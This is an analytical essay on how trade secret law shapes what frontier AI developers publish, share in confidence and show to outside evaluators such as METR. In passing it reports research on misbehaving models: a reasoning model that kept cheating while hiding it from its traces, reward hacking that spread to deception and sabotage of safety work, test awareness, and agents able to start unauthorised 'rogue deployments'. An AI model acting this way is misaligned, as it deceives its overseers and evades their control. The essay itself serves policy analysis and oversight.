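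Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies revealed less about who their customers were after state courts accepted the inevitable disclosure doctrine. The drop was larger in industries where new competitors threatened to enter. Competitors can use a customer list but have little use for an earnings forecast, so these findings are fairly good evidence that companies were worried about competition rather than investors.

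Neither result concerns scientific findings, and a customer list is very different from a safety test. Still, Glaeser's result suggests that the volume of publication is a poor measure of an AI developer's openness, because a company can publish more pages every year while telling outsiders less about how it trains its models.

### Wartime secrecy and earlier publication

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, and it lifted the orders in bulk when the war ended. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that companies which received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some companies stopped patenting for a time. The orders also kept inventions off the market and reduced how much others built on them.

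An earlier draft of Gross's paper found that later patents cited secret inventions filed in 1945 about 15% more often than those filed in 1940, according to *Fact of the Week* (2019) from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank. The 1940 inventions had usually stayed secret for longer, but five years of war had also changed what people were working on, so secrecy may explain only part of the difference.

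Gross found that the secrecy orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, so they seem to have achieved their purpose. But the orders were compulsory, and inventors could not sell what they had made. A trade secret owner chooses secrecy and profits from it, so trade secrecy should affect motivation much less. The effect on outsiders could be similar, because they can't build on inventions that are kept secret.

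A 1999 law reduced secrecy by requiring the United States to publish patent applications 18 months after filing. Previously, it had published them only when it granted the patents. The change made the average invention public about a year and a half sooner. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compares American patents with European patents on the same inventions, because the law did not affect the European patents. After the law, the American patents received more citations and received them sooner. Inventors abandoned fewer applications, and near-identical patents overlapped less, which suggests that companies wasted less effort on work others had already done.

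Earlier publication also helped inventors find customers. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that companies in the biomedical industry licensed inventions about 10 months sooner after the change. Publication solved Arrow's problem of how to sell an idea without giving it away, but only because inventors had applied for patents and could expect to stop readers from using their inventions without paying. A developer that publishes an unpatented training method has no such protection. The two studies are therefore good evidence that others benefit from faster publication, but much weaker evidence that AI developers would lose little from publishing faster.

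### How research can rise while learning falls

Png found that secrecy law raises research spending, while most of the other studies found less patenting, less disclosure or less learning. These results are consistent, because being able to keep its results secret leads a company to do more research and leaves its competitors with less to learn from. The effect on overall progress depends on how much companies rely on each other's work.

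A rough calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a company does 100 units of research and learns the equivalent of another 50 units from its competitors. Suppose also that a stronger statute raises every company's research by 3%, as in Png's two high-technology industries, and reduces what companies learn from a given amount of their competitors' research by Wang's 27% or 51%.

| | Before | After, with 27% less learning | After, with 51% less learning |
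|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | 100 | 103 | 103 |
| Learned from competitors | 50 | 37.6 | 25.2 |
| Total | 150 | 140.6 | 128.2 |

The company ends up 6% or 15% worse off, depending on the case, even though everyone does more research. It would gain from the statute only if what it learned from others before the statute equaled less than about 12% of its own research in the milder case, or 6% in the other. Frontier developers learn far more than that from each other. For example, the network design behind nearly all of their models comes from a 2017 paper by Google researchers.

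The calculation combines two samples that don't match, and it counts a unit of borrowed research the same as a unit of the company's own. It also leaves out duplicated research, which would make secrecy look worse, and research that companies would not have started without legal protection, which would make secrecy look better. Some theorists expect stronger protection to help knowledge spread, because companies that feel safe are more willing to set up near their competitors. Wang's results suggest that this effect, if it exists, is smaller than the direct loss.

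None of these researchers measured confidential sharing, which is where Lemley's theory makes its strongest prediction. If a developer shows its training methods to an outside evaluator under a duty of confidence, the disclosure won't appear in any patent, citation or annual report. So even if the data show that trade secret law reduces public knowledge, they don't refute Lemley's claim that it increases private disclosure.

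### Do the results carry over to frontier AI?

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most of the American ones are in California, so there is no similar group under a different law to compare them with. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also took effect everywhere in the United States at once. An average across thousands of listed companies is weak evidence of how five or six will behave when each knows exactly who would benefit from its disclosures. Li and colleagues found the strongest effects where competitors threatened to enter, which suggests that frontier developers would be more secretive than the average company.

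Png compared weak and patchy case law with a modern statute, which frontier developers have had from the start. A small change to that statute today, such as shifting who must prove that a secret was readily ascertainable, would probably do much less than adopting the whole Act did in the 1980s.

Trade secret law has not stopped AI researchers from changing employers often and moving between the companies where their knowledge is most useful. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks professional profiles, reported in 2025 that about 80% of the people Anthropic hired stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. These figures cover departures of all kinds and don't measure how many more people would have moved under a different law.

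Competitors also catch up quickly. The research group Epoch AI has tracked how long the best open-weight models, which anybody can download, take to match the best models of any kind. In late 2024 it put the lag at about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combined many benchmarks, it estimated an average lag of about three months since 2023. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average. The estimates vary with the method and the models compared, but the lag was still a matter of months in late 2026.

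Competitors can reproduce a secret method quickly, as happened with training models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its recipe secret when it released o1 in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, along with its weights and a paper describing its training. OpenAI's secrecy therefore protected its lead for about four months. Some of DeepSeek's speed may have come from distillation, as OpenAI alleges, and some from its own research and published work. Competitors also learned from o1's release that the approach worked, which a company can't hide while selling the product.

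A short lag therefore doesn't prove that secrets leak. Competitors might catch up by rediscovering a method, copying a model's outputs, hiring people who know the method, or reading papers, and benchmark scores look the same in each case. The lag also covers only released models. Leading developers often test a model internally for months before release, so the real gap is probably longer.

If rivals typically catch up within six months, openness could save them at most about six months on any one method, which limits how much trade secret law can slow the spread of capabilities. The 1999 patent law brought publication forward by 18 months, and the drop that Contigiani and colleagues measured appeared two years after a ruling, by which time an AI training method may be out of date. Secrecy can still waste a lot of money. If five developers each spend $50 million to discover that the same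 approach fails, four of them have spent a total of $200 million to learn what the first could have told them.

Safety methods may spread much more slowly than capabilities. A developer that falls behind on coding loses customers, so it has a strong reason to work out what its competitors did. It has less reason to rediscover a test that shows when a model is deceiving its users, and it may not know that the test exists. Neither customers nor people who rank models by benchmark scores would notice that the test was missing. Safety methods could therefore take years to spread even if capabilities take only a few months. On the other hand, developers have less reason to hide a safety method, because it usually has less commercial value than a training recipe. Companies disclose too little for outsiders to compile a complete record of when each developer adopted particular tests and safeguards,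 which would be needed to measure how slowly safety methods spread.

### When slower spread is safer

Economists usually count it as a benefit when one inventor builds on another's work. That is reasonable for soap and most computers, but some AI knowledge is dangerous. A method that teaches a model to work on a software project for days also makes it better at breaking into other people's systems. Once an open-weight model catches up with the leading models, anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, and the original developer cannot prevent this. Software companies and governments can prepare only during the lag before that happens. If secrecy extended the lag from four months to eight, they would have twice as long to repair the flaws such a model could find.

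Gross's wartime evidence suggests that secrecy can keep dangerous technology hidden, while hindering some later research. But officials ordered secrecy for inventions that mattered to the war. Under trade secret law, the owner decides what to keep secret, and may publish a dangerous method or withhold a useful safety test for as long as it has commercial value.

A researcher who changes employers may bring both capability and safety knowledge with her. For example, she may know how to train a model that can find software flaws and how to test whether it will refuse to exploit them. If fear of a lawsuit keeps her from sharing either, the new employer will probably still work out the training method, because it has a commercial reason to, but it may never build the test.

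## Deciding which safety findings to publish

Publishing a safety paper spreads knowledge much further than a researcher changing jobs does, but it may also reveal how the developer trains its models. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a reasoning model for writing about cheating in its reasoning traces, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Other developers needed to know this because the penalty is an obvious thing to try. To warn them, OpenAI had to describe part of how it trains models to reason.

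A developer that withholds a finding can still publish it later, but once a paper is out, rivals can read it and the developer permanently loses trade secret protection for whatever the paper discloses. The rest of its training recipe stays protected unless a skilled reader could easily work it out from the paper.

Developers have a financial reason to delay publishing safety findings that reveal trade secrets. Suppose a safety paper would reveal a training trick that is worth $2 million a month to the developer as long as its rivals lack it, and the rivals will probably discover it in six months. Publishing now would cost the developer about $12 million, and waiting six months would avoid almost all of that loss. Other companies' users would go without the safety method in the meantime, at no cost to the developer.

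### Four kinds of finding

How much a developer gives away depends mostly on what kind of finding it publishes.

| Finding | What rivals gain | What the public gains | What the developer can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Little, unless the model is unreleased | A basis for deciding how to use or restrict the model | The model's harmful answers |
| Testing methods | The cost of designing the test | A way to check other developers' models | Most of the questions |
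| Mitigations (ways to make a model safer) | A cheaper way to fix their own models | Safer models, and a chance to find flaws in the fix | Exact settings and unrelated parts of the training |
| Training details that explain a risk | Possibly a more capable model | A warning about methods that cause trouble | Costs, model size and data mix, but not the step that caused the problem |

Researchers published only part of the testing method behind the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test. The paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities, and it describes how the researchers wrote and checked the questions. But they kept the questions private. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge the questions' quality, which is a real loss, but the score is still useful.

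Developers can often publish a safety mitigation without revealing much else about how they train their models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety work. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. A competitor could try this immediately, but would learn little more about Anthropic's training methods than that some of its training tasks could be gamed.

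Deciding whether to publish training details is hard because a safety result may mean nothing without them. In December 2026, Anthropic released misbehaviour scores (lower is better) for four models that had gone through the later stages of training together. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2 as the underlying models became larger and stronger. Readers need to know how the models differed to learn anything from this, but they don't need the exact sizes or training data. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

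### Three reasons for silence

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. Developers have often given the two reasons together since then, but their technical reports seldom mention a third, fear of lawsuits.

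Companies keep commercial secrets to stay ahead of rivals. That is no reason to hide a finding from a regulator or a university researcher who will keep it confidential, and it no longer applies once rivals have caught up. Of the three interests, trade secret law protects only this commercial one.

A developer that discovers a way to get bomb-making instructions from a model should not post it online, where attackers could find it, but it has good reason to tell its rivals, whose models may have the same flaw. How long it should withhold the finding from the public depends on whether anyone can fix the problem. Developers can publish a flaw in a filter after they repair it, but a recipe for a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

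A company may also withhold a safety finding for fear of liability, because publishing it can show courts and regulators that the company knew of a danger before somebody got hurt. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI published the estimate, which doctors could use, even though lawyers for families suing the company over suicides could use it too. Liability also gives developers a reason to keep quiet about their training data, even if no rival would want that data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Trade secret status does little to ease these worries, because courts can make a company hand over secret documents under a protective order.

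A practical way to tell why a developer wants to withhold a safety finding is to ask whom it would tell in confidence. If it would tell a regulator but not a rival, its concern is probably commercial. If it would tell a rival but not the public, it is probably worried about misuse. If it would rather not have the finding written down at all, it is probably worried about legal liability.

Some explanations for withholding information don't separate commercial reasons from safety reasons. Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR, an evaluation group, found most informative. It did this to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A faster rival would take customers from Anthropic, but Anthropic also thinks that faster progress is dangerous. The explanation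 is consistent with either motive, and outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have removed if safety were its only concern.

### What developers have published and withheld

OpenAI restricted access to its models before it stopped publishing details about them. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (Sapkota, Raza and Karkee, 2025) dates the company's move towards secrecy to GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI withheld after releasing those of GPT-1 and GPT-2. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size, its design and the proportions of its training data. OpenAI stopped giving such details in its GPT-4 report, and leading closed developers have mostly done the same.

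Google DeepMind tightened its rules on papers as well. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 paper on the network design behind modern language models. Former staff said the company was reluctant to publish work that made Google's Gemini look worse than its competitors, and that it had blocked a paper on flaws in ChatGPT because the paper might seem hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. A six-month delay does little harm to the public if the paper is about efficiency, but it can leave users unaware of a weakness in a model they rely on.

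Other developers distinguish between safety and capability research in their publication policies. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that it would publish less overall because of safety concerns but would share more safety research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish capabilities work, to avoid speeding up progress. Neither policy settles how to handle a paper that contains both kinds of research.

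Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing how they trained it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models described as open and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, including safety practices and testing before release.

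The longest-running measure of all this is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from researchers at Stanford and other universities. They score each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it discloses the size of its model. The questions cover the resources that went into the model, the model itself (including its risks and tests) and how people use it. The average score rose sharply in the second edition and then fell back:

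| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 41 |

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index, because the researchers revised many questions for the 2025 edition and added companies, including some that disclose very little. Scores also depend on effort. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. The three averages are therefore weak evidence that any particular company has become more secretive.

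Companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, scored well above those that sell to consumers on transparency. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these five want to avoid a low score but see nothing to gain from a high one. A total score could hide what matters for safety, because a company can earn points for publishing its usage policy while withholding an alarming test result.

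### Anthropic's statement on training compute

Developers sometimes disclose information they have long kept secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about a month to reach 10²⁶.

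Outsiders had usually guessed that Anthropic used more training compute. The difference matters because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model, as 机器之心 pointed out, so they could miss some of the most capable models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. He accepted that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the issue was now too important for secrecy.

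The harm to Anthropic is probably modest. A rival that spends several times as much on each model now knows that large savings are possible, but not how to achieve them. Anthropic gave an upper limit for "most" models rather than a figure for each one. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded it. The limit was nevertheless precise enough to change the argument about regulation. backslashN worried that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters would become much harder to enforce.

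Anthropic made this disclosure in its reply to one by OpenAI. On November 22, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent. He wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

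Outsiders soon analyzed the figures without needing any part of OpenAI's training recipe. Two days after the figures' release, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, showed with a colleague at METR that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as evidence against the common view that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

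In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied "in kind" with Anthropic's own curve. It included three unreleased models, the newest of which scored 186.3 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Outsiders could therefore see roughly how far ahead the company's internal models were. They still couldn't compare the two companies' loss directly because, as Faisal (2026) explained in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measured it on its own data. Keeping the test data private protected the companies' secrets but made loss much less useful as a common limit.

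This exchange is good evidence that developers can publish sensitive figures when they want to. Trade secret law did not prevent it, since an owner may disclose its own secrets at any time. But both companies were arguing for their own proposals on how to slow AI development, and the figures supported their arguments. Anthropic had also released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives useful information on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. A company with less flattering figures would have had less reason to publish them.

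### Sharing in confidence

Lemley's theory starts from Arrow's problem of how to sell an idea without giving it away. The sharing it predicts is mostly private, so publication records can't be used to test it properly.

Suppose one developer has a method that halves how often its models deceive users, and offers it to a competitor for $10 million. The competitor doesn't know whether the method would work on its own models, or whether its own researchers have already thought of it. If the seller explains the method, the competitor gets it for free, but without an explanation the competitor won't offer much, because a seller with a useless method could make the same claims.

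An NDA lets a competitor learn a method before having the right to use it. The competitor first agrees to keep the explanation confidential and to use the method only if the two companies make a deal. Trade secret law strengthens this arrangement because it can also apply to companies that never signed the NDA.

The competitor may still refuse to sign because, if its own researchers are working on something similar, it might later have to prove that they did not take the idea from the seller. To avoid this problem, the seller could explain the method to an outside expert instead. It could also delay the explanation and first apply the method to a small open model, letting the competitor test the model before and after. This would show that the method works without revealing how.

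Arrow's problem matters less for safety methods than for most inventions, because developers may be willing to give them away, and then nobody has to agree on a price. Developers have a reason to share, since an accident at one company could bring lawsuits and strict regulation to all of them. The owner may still worry that sharing a method will reveal a valuable training trick, and an NDA offers little protection against this. A competitor's engineers can promise to use only the safety part, but they can't forget the rest, and the owner would struggle to detect whether they had used it.

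The Frontier Model Forum is the main formal channel for confidential sharing between frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats such as attempts to misuse models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Forum also publishes general papers on testing and safety practice.

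Confidentiality probably makes members more willing to talk, as Lemley would expect. But the agreement mostly covers information that companies want their competitors to have, since the same attacker may try several models in a week. For the same reason, banks have exchanged warnings about hackers for decades. The agreement does not require members to share training recipes, and the public can't see how much they tell each other. Competition law also gives members reason to be cautious, because rivals that exchange plans about products or spending may look like a cartel.

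Developers can also share results without sharing methods. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published what they found. The tests required only access to the models, so neither company had to explain how it had trained its own.

### The case against obscurity

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish weaknesses, and most now favour openness. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system. A leaked key is much easier to replace than a whole system.

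Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy as the main defence. Attackers can look for flaws that nobody has published, while a company that hides its design may wrongly believe it is safe. Publication lets more people find mistakes and helps other designers avoid repeating them. To limit the harm, researchers usually tell the company about a flaw first and publish after it has had time to fix it.

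There is a strong argument for publishing how a safeguard works. Suppose a developer uses a second model to block dangerous requests. If this filter fails as soon as attackers know how it works, it was probably weak to begin with, and the developer would do better to learn that from friendly researchers. But Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only when people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

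The comparison between software bugs and AI safety findings has limits. A software company can often repair a bug in days, but developers have no complete fix for the tricks that get models to ignore their safeguards, so the problem may remain after a waiting period ends. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test. Some findings reveal dangerous information about biology or weapons, and a software update cannot undo that.

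Kerckhoffs's principle also applies poorly to weights. They contain the model's design, but an attacker who has them can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't lock the attacker out by issuing a new key. The principle also gives no reason to publish a training recipe merely because competitors would find it useful, and Hall and colleagues don't argue that it does. They present openness as a way to reason about what to disclose and to whom. Their argument therefore favours publishing mitigations and test results, but is much weaker for publishing weights, test questions and recipes.

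### How much of the silence comes from trade secret law?

Developers would probably still withhold most of what they now keep secret if trade secret law disappeared. A competitor that reads a training recipe can use it immediately, so the developer loses its lead whether or not it can sue. Without the right to sue, the developer might guard the recipe even more closely, as Lemley predicts.

The timing also suggests that competition, rather than a change in trade secret law, led OpenAI to disclose less. Google published the transformer architecture in 2017, a year after the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect, and OpenAI described GPT-3 in some detail in 2020. The law was the same when OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, but by then ChatGPT had attracted an enormous number of users and competitors were rushing to catch up. IBM discloses far more than OpenAI under the same federal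 law, though it also has less to lose because its models are not at the frontier.

Still, a law that stays the same can matter more once the secrets it protects become valuable. Studies of other industries found that companies patented less and revealed less about their customers when the law protected secrets more strongly, so the effect is unlikely to be zero. It also probably differs between the four kinds of finding:

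- **Training details:** Competition explains nearly all of the silence, and trade secret law adds a little by making secrecy more valuable.
- **Testing methods:** Developers mostly want to keep questions out of training data and away from people who might misuse them.
- **Mitigations:** Developers publish many of these already. The law matters most when a mitigation is hard to separate from the rest of the recipe.
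- **Test results:** Embarrassment and liability are more likely reasons for silence, and trade secret law barely protects against either.

Trade secret law may influence the people who review papers more than the executives who set policy. A company lawyer who approves a paper that reveals a secret could be blamed for an irreversible mistake, but is unlikely to get credit if the paper makes another company's model safer. Employees usually sign confidentiality agreements that cover far more than trade secrets, partly because courts treat such agreements as reasonable measures to protect secrets. Researchers therefore need permission to publish even harmless findings, and the reviewer has little reason to give it.

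A developer could correct this without a change in the law. It could publish safety findings by default after, say, 60 days, unless a reviewer objects in writing, identifying the passages at issue and whether the concern is competition, misuse or liability. The authors could then remove a commercially valuable setting or wait for a fix instead of abandoning the paper. An objection based only on liability would go to a senior executive, because a finding that could embarrass the company in court may be one that users urgently need.

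## Giving outside evaluators and regulators access

A developer can show its trade secrets to outsiders without losing its rights in them, as long as they owe it a duty of confidence. An evaluator who has signed an NDA is in much the same position as an employee. Rockwell let outside machine shops copy its drawings and still got its case to a jury. So a developer can't plausibly argue that accepting an audit would forfeit its trade secrets, though it may have other good reasons to refuse, such as doubts about the evaluator's security.

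Trade secret law gives evaluators no right to see anything. The developer chooses the evaluator, decides what to show, and can insist on approving whatever the evaluator publishes. The developer would have most of this power even without trade secret law, because it owns the computers. Trade secret law also lets it threaten to sue an evaluator who publishes too much for misappropriation.

Evaluators, like developers, need to keep some information secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a privacy problem as an overlap between what one side needs to know and what the other wants to hide, and calls the problem mutual when there is an overlap in both directions. For example, an evaluator may need training details, while the developer may want the test questions to check its score. Evaluators want to keep those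 questions out of training data, but a developer can log any question that reaches its model through its own interface. For that reason, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, not the version its creators guard most closely.

### What each level of access can show

An evaluator with an ordinary account can prove that a model has a flaw but can rarely prove that it doesn't. If a model sabotages its user's work in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. Refusals are also ambiguous. When a released model won't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may have blocked the answer.

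Bucknall and colleagues want evaluators to have a version of the model without safeguards. They also think evaluators would benefit from seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers must ask about 320 times to estimate that figure to within five percentage points, but one who sees the probabilities has to ask only once. Developers have a reason to hide these probabilities, because researchers used them in 2024 to recover part of two OpenAI models.

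Fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on chosen examples, can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss, and it shows how easily a customer could train the safeguards away. A developer can offer fine-tuning through an interface without sharing the weights. An evaluator who has the weights can also search automatically for inputs that defeat the safeguards and examine the model's internal workings for the causes of its behaviour.

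Training data can change what a test result means. GPT-4 impressed researchers in 2023 by drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that the model's training data may have contained many such drawings.

Internal documents are the best source of answers to questions about the company rather than the model. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that a survey of how staff used the models had a small sample and questionable framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reviewer who has only a company's report can find gaps in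 its reasoning but may miss evidence that the company never mentioned.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | That a flaw or ability exists | Whether others exist, and what the model can do without safeguards |
| Queries to a version without safeguards | Roughly what the model can do, and how much the safeguards help | Whether the model is holding back |
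| Fine-tuning | Abilities that ordinary questions miss | Why the model has them |
| Weights and internal activity | Some causes of the model's behaviour | How the company uses the model |
| Internal documents, data and staff | What the company knows, and how it uses and monitors its models | Anything the company did not record or show |

An evaluator doesn't always need the level of access that exposes the most valuable secrets. A version of the model without safeguards is more useful than the company's research plans for testing whether the model could help somebody build a weapon. The plans are more useful for judging whether the company is close to automating its own research.

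### The terms of access

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw reasoning traces, and told it how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" but could not make them very hard to shut down.

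METR later reviewed only Anthropic, on different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's argument about models that act against their developer's intentions. In November, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| | Pilot with four developers | October review | November assessment |
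|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Internal models and non-public information | One internal report | Internal data and interviews with staff |
| What the company could do | Redact its own information, or leave silently | Veto the review, or redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
| What readers learned about redactions | Only those METR considered highly relevant | There were none | They covered most of the best evidence |

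A developer that chooses its evaluator can pick a lenient one without asking for leniency. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) tries to limit this by requiring independence, which rules out evaluators that own shares in the company. METR accepts free use of developers' models but takes no payment from them, though it still needs companies to invite it back. In its report on the pilot, METR admitted that its working relationships affected which redactions it opposed. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each decision may have been reasonable, but they all favoured the companies.

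If an independent review has a narrow scope, a company can advertise it even though it didn't cover the main problem. Jurkovic and colleagues warned that their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied on a single internal document. Other people tend to leave out such warnings when they summarise the result.

A veto is worse, because it can leave readers with only the favourable reviews. Anthropic didn't use its veto in October, but readers can't tell from one published review whether another went unpublished. The company has since given up some of this power. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis under the arrangement it announced on October 15. The arrangement gives six METR staff company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team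 has.

If developers can leave a study without disclosure, their withdrawal can distort the report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose ten developers join a study, three get alarming results, and two of those three leave. The published report then shows a problem at one company in eight, instead of three in ten. Announcing the participants at the start would solve this. Medical journals similarly require researchers to register a trial before it begins.

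Confidentiality duties also affect what evaluators can say outside their reports. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and the use of animal codenames for unreleased models. Its staff may not use non-public information when commenting on developers, and new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that some of the people who know most about the risks can say very little about them. An NDA between a developer and an evaluator also doesn't protect a developer's employee who approaches the evaluator without permission.

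Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March, and had tried and failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes neither attack exposed sensitive information. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that the thieves used $600,000 of free credits and that nobody noticed for weeks. An evaluator that kept a copy of a frontier model's weights would need much better security than that. Working on the developer's computers is usually safer, but it lets the developer watch what evaluators do.

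### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Their effort was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and they held about fifteen interviews. They also saw internal data on training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of this access as "unprecedented". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

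METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

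METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no shortage of data or computing power holding progress back.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers, but METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. METR was also allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

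Readers can examine the benchmark trend for themselves, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. That analysis matters more for predicting what happens next, because a doubling of speed is much less worrying if a bottleneck will soon limit it.

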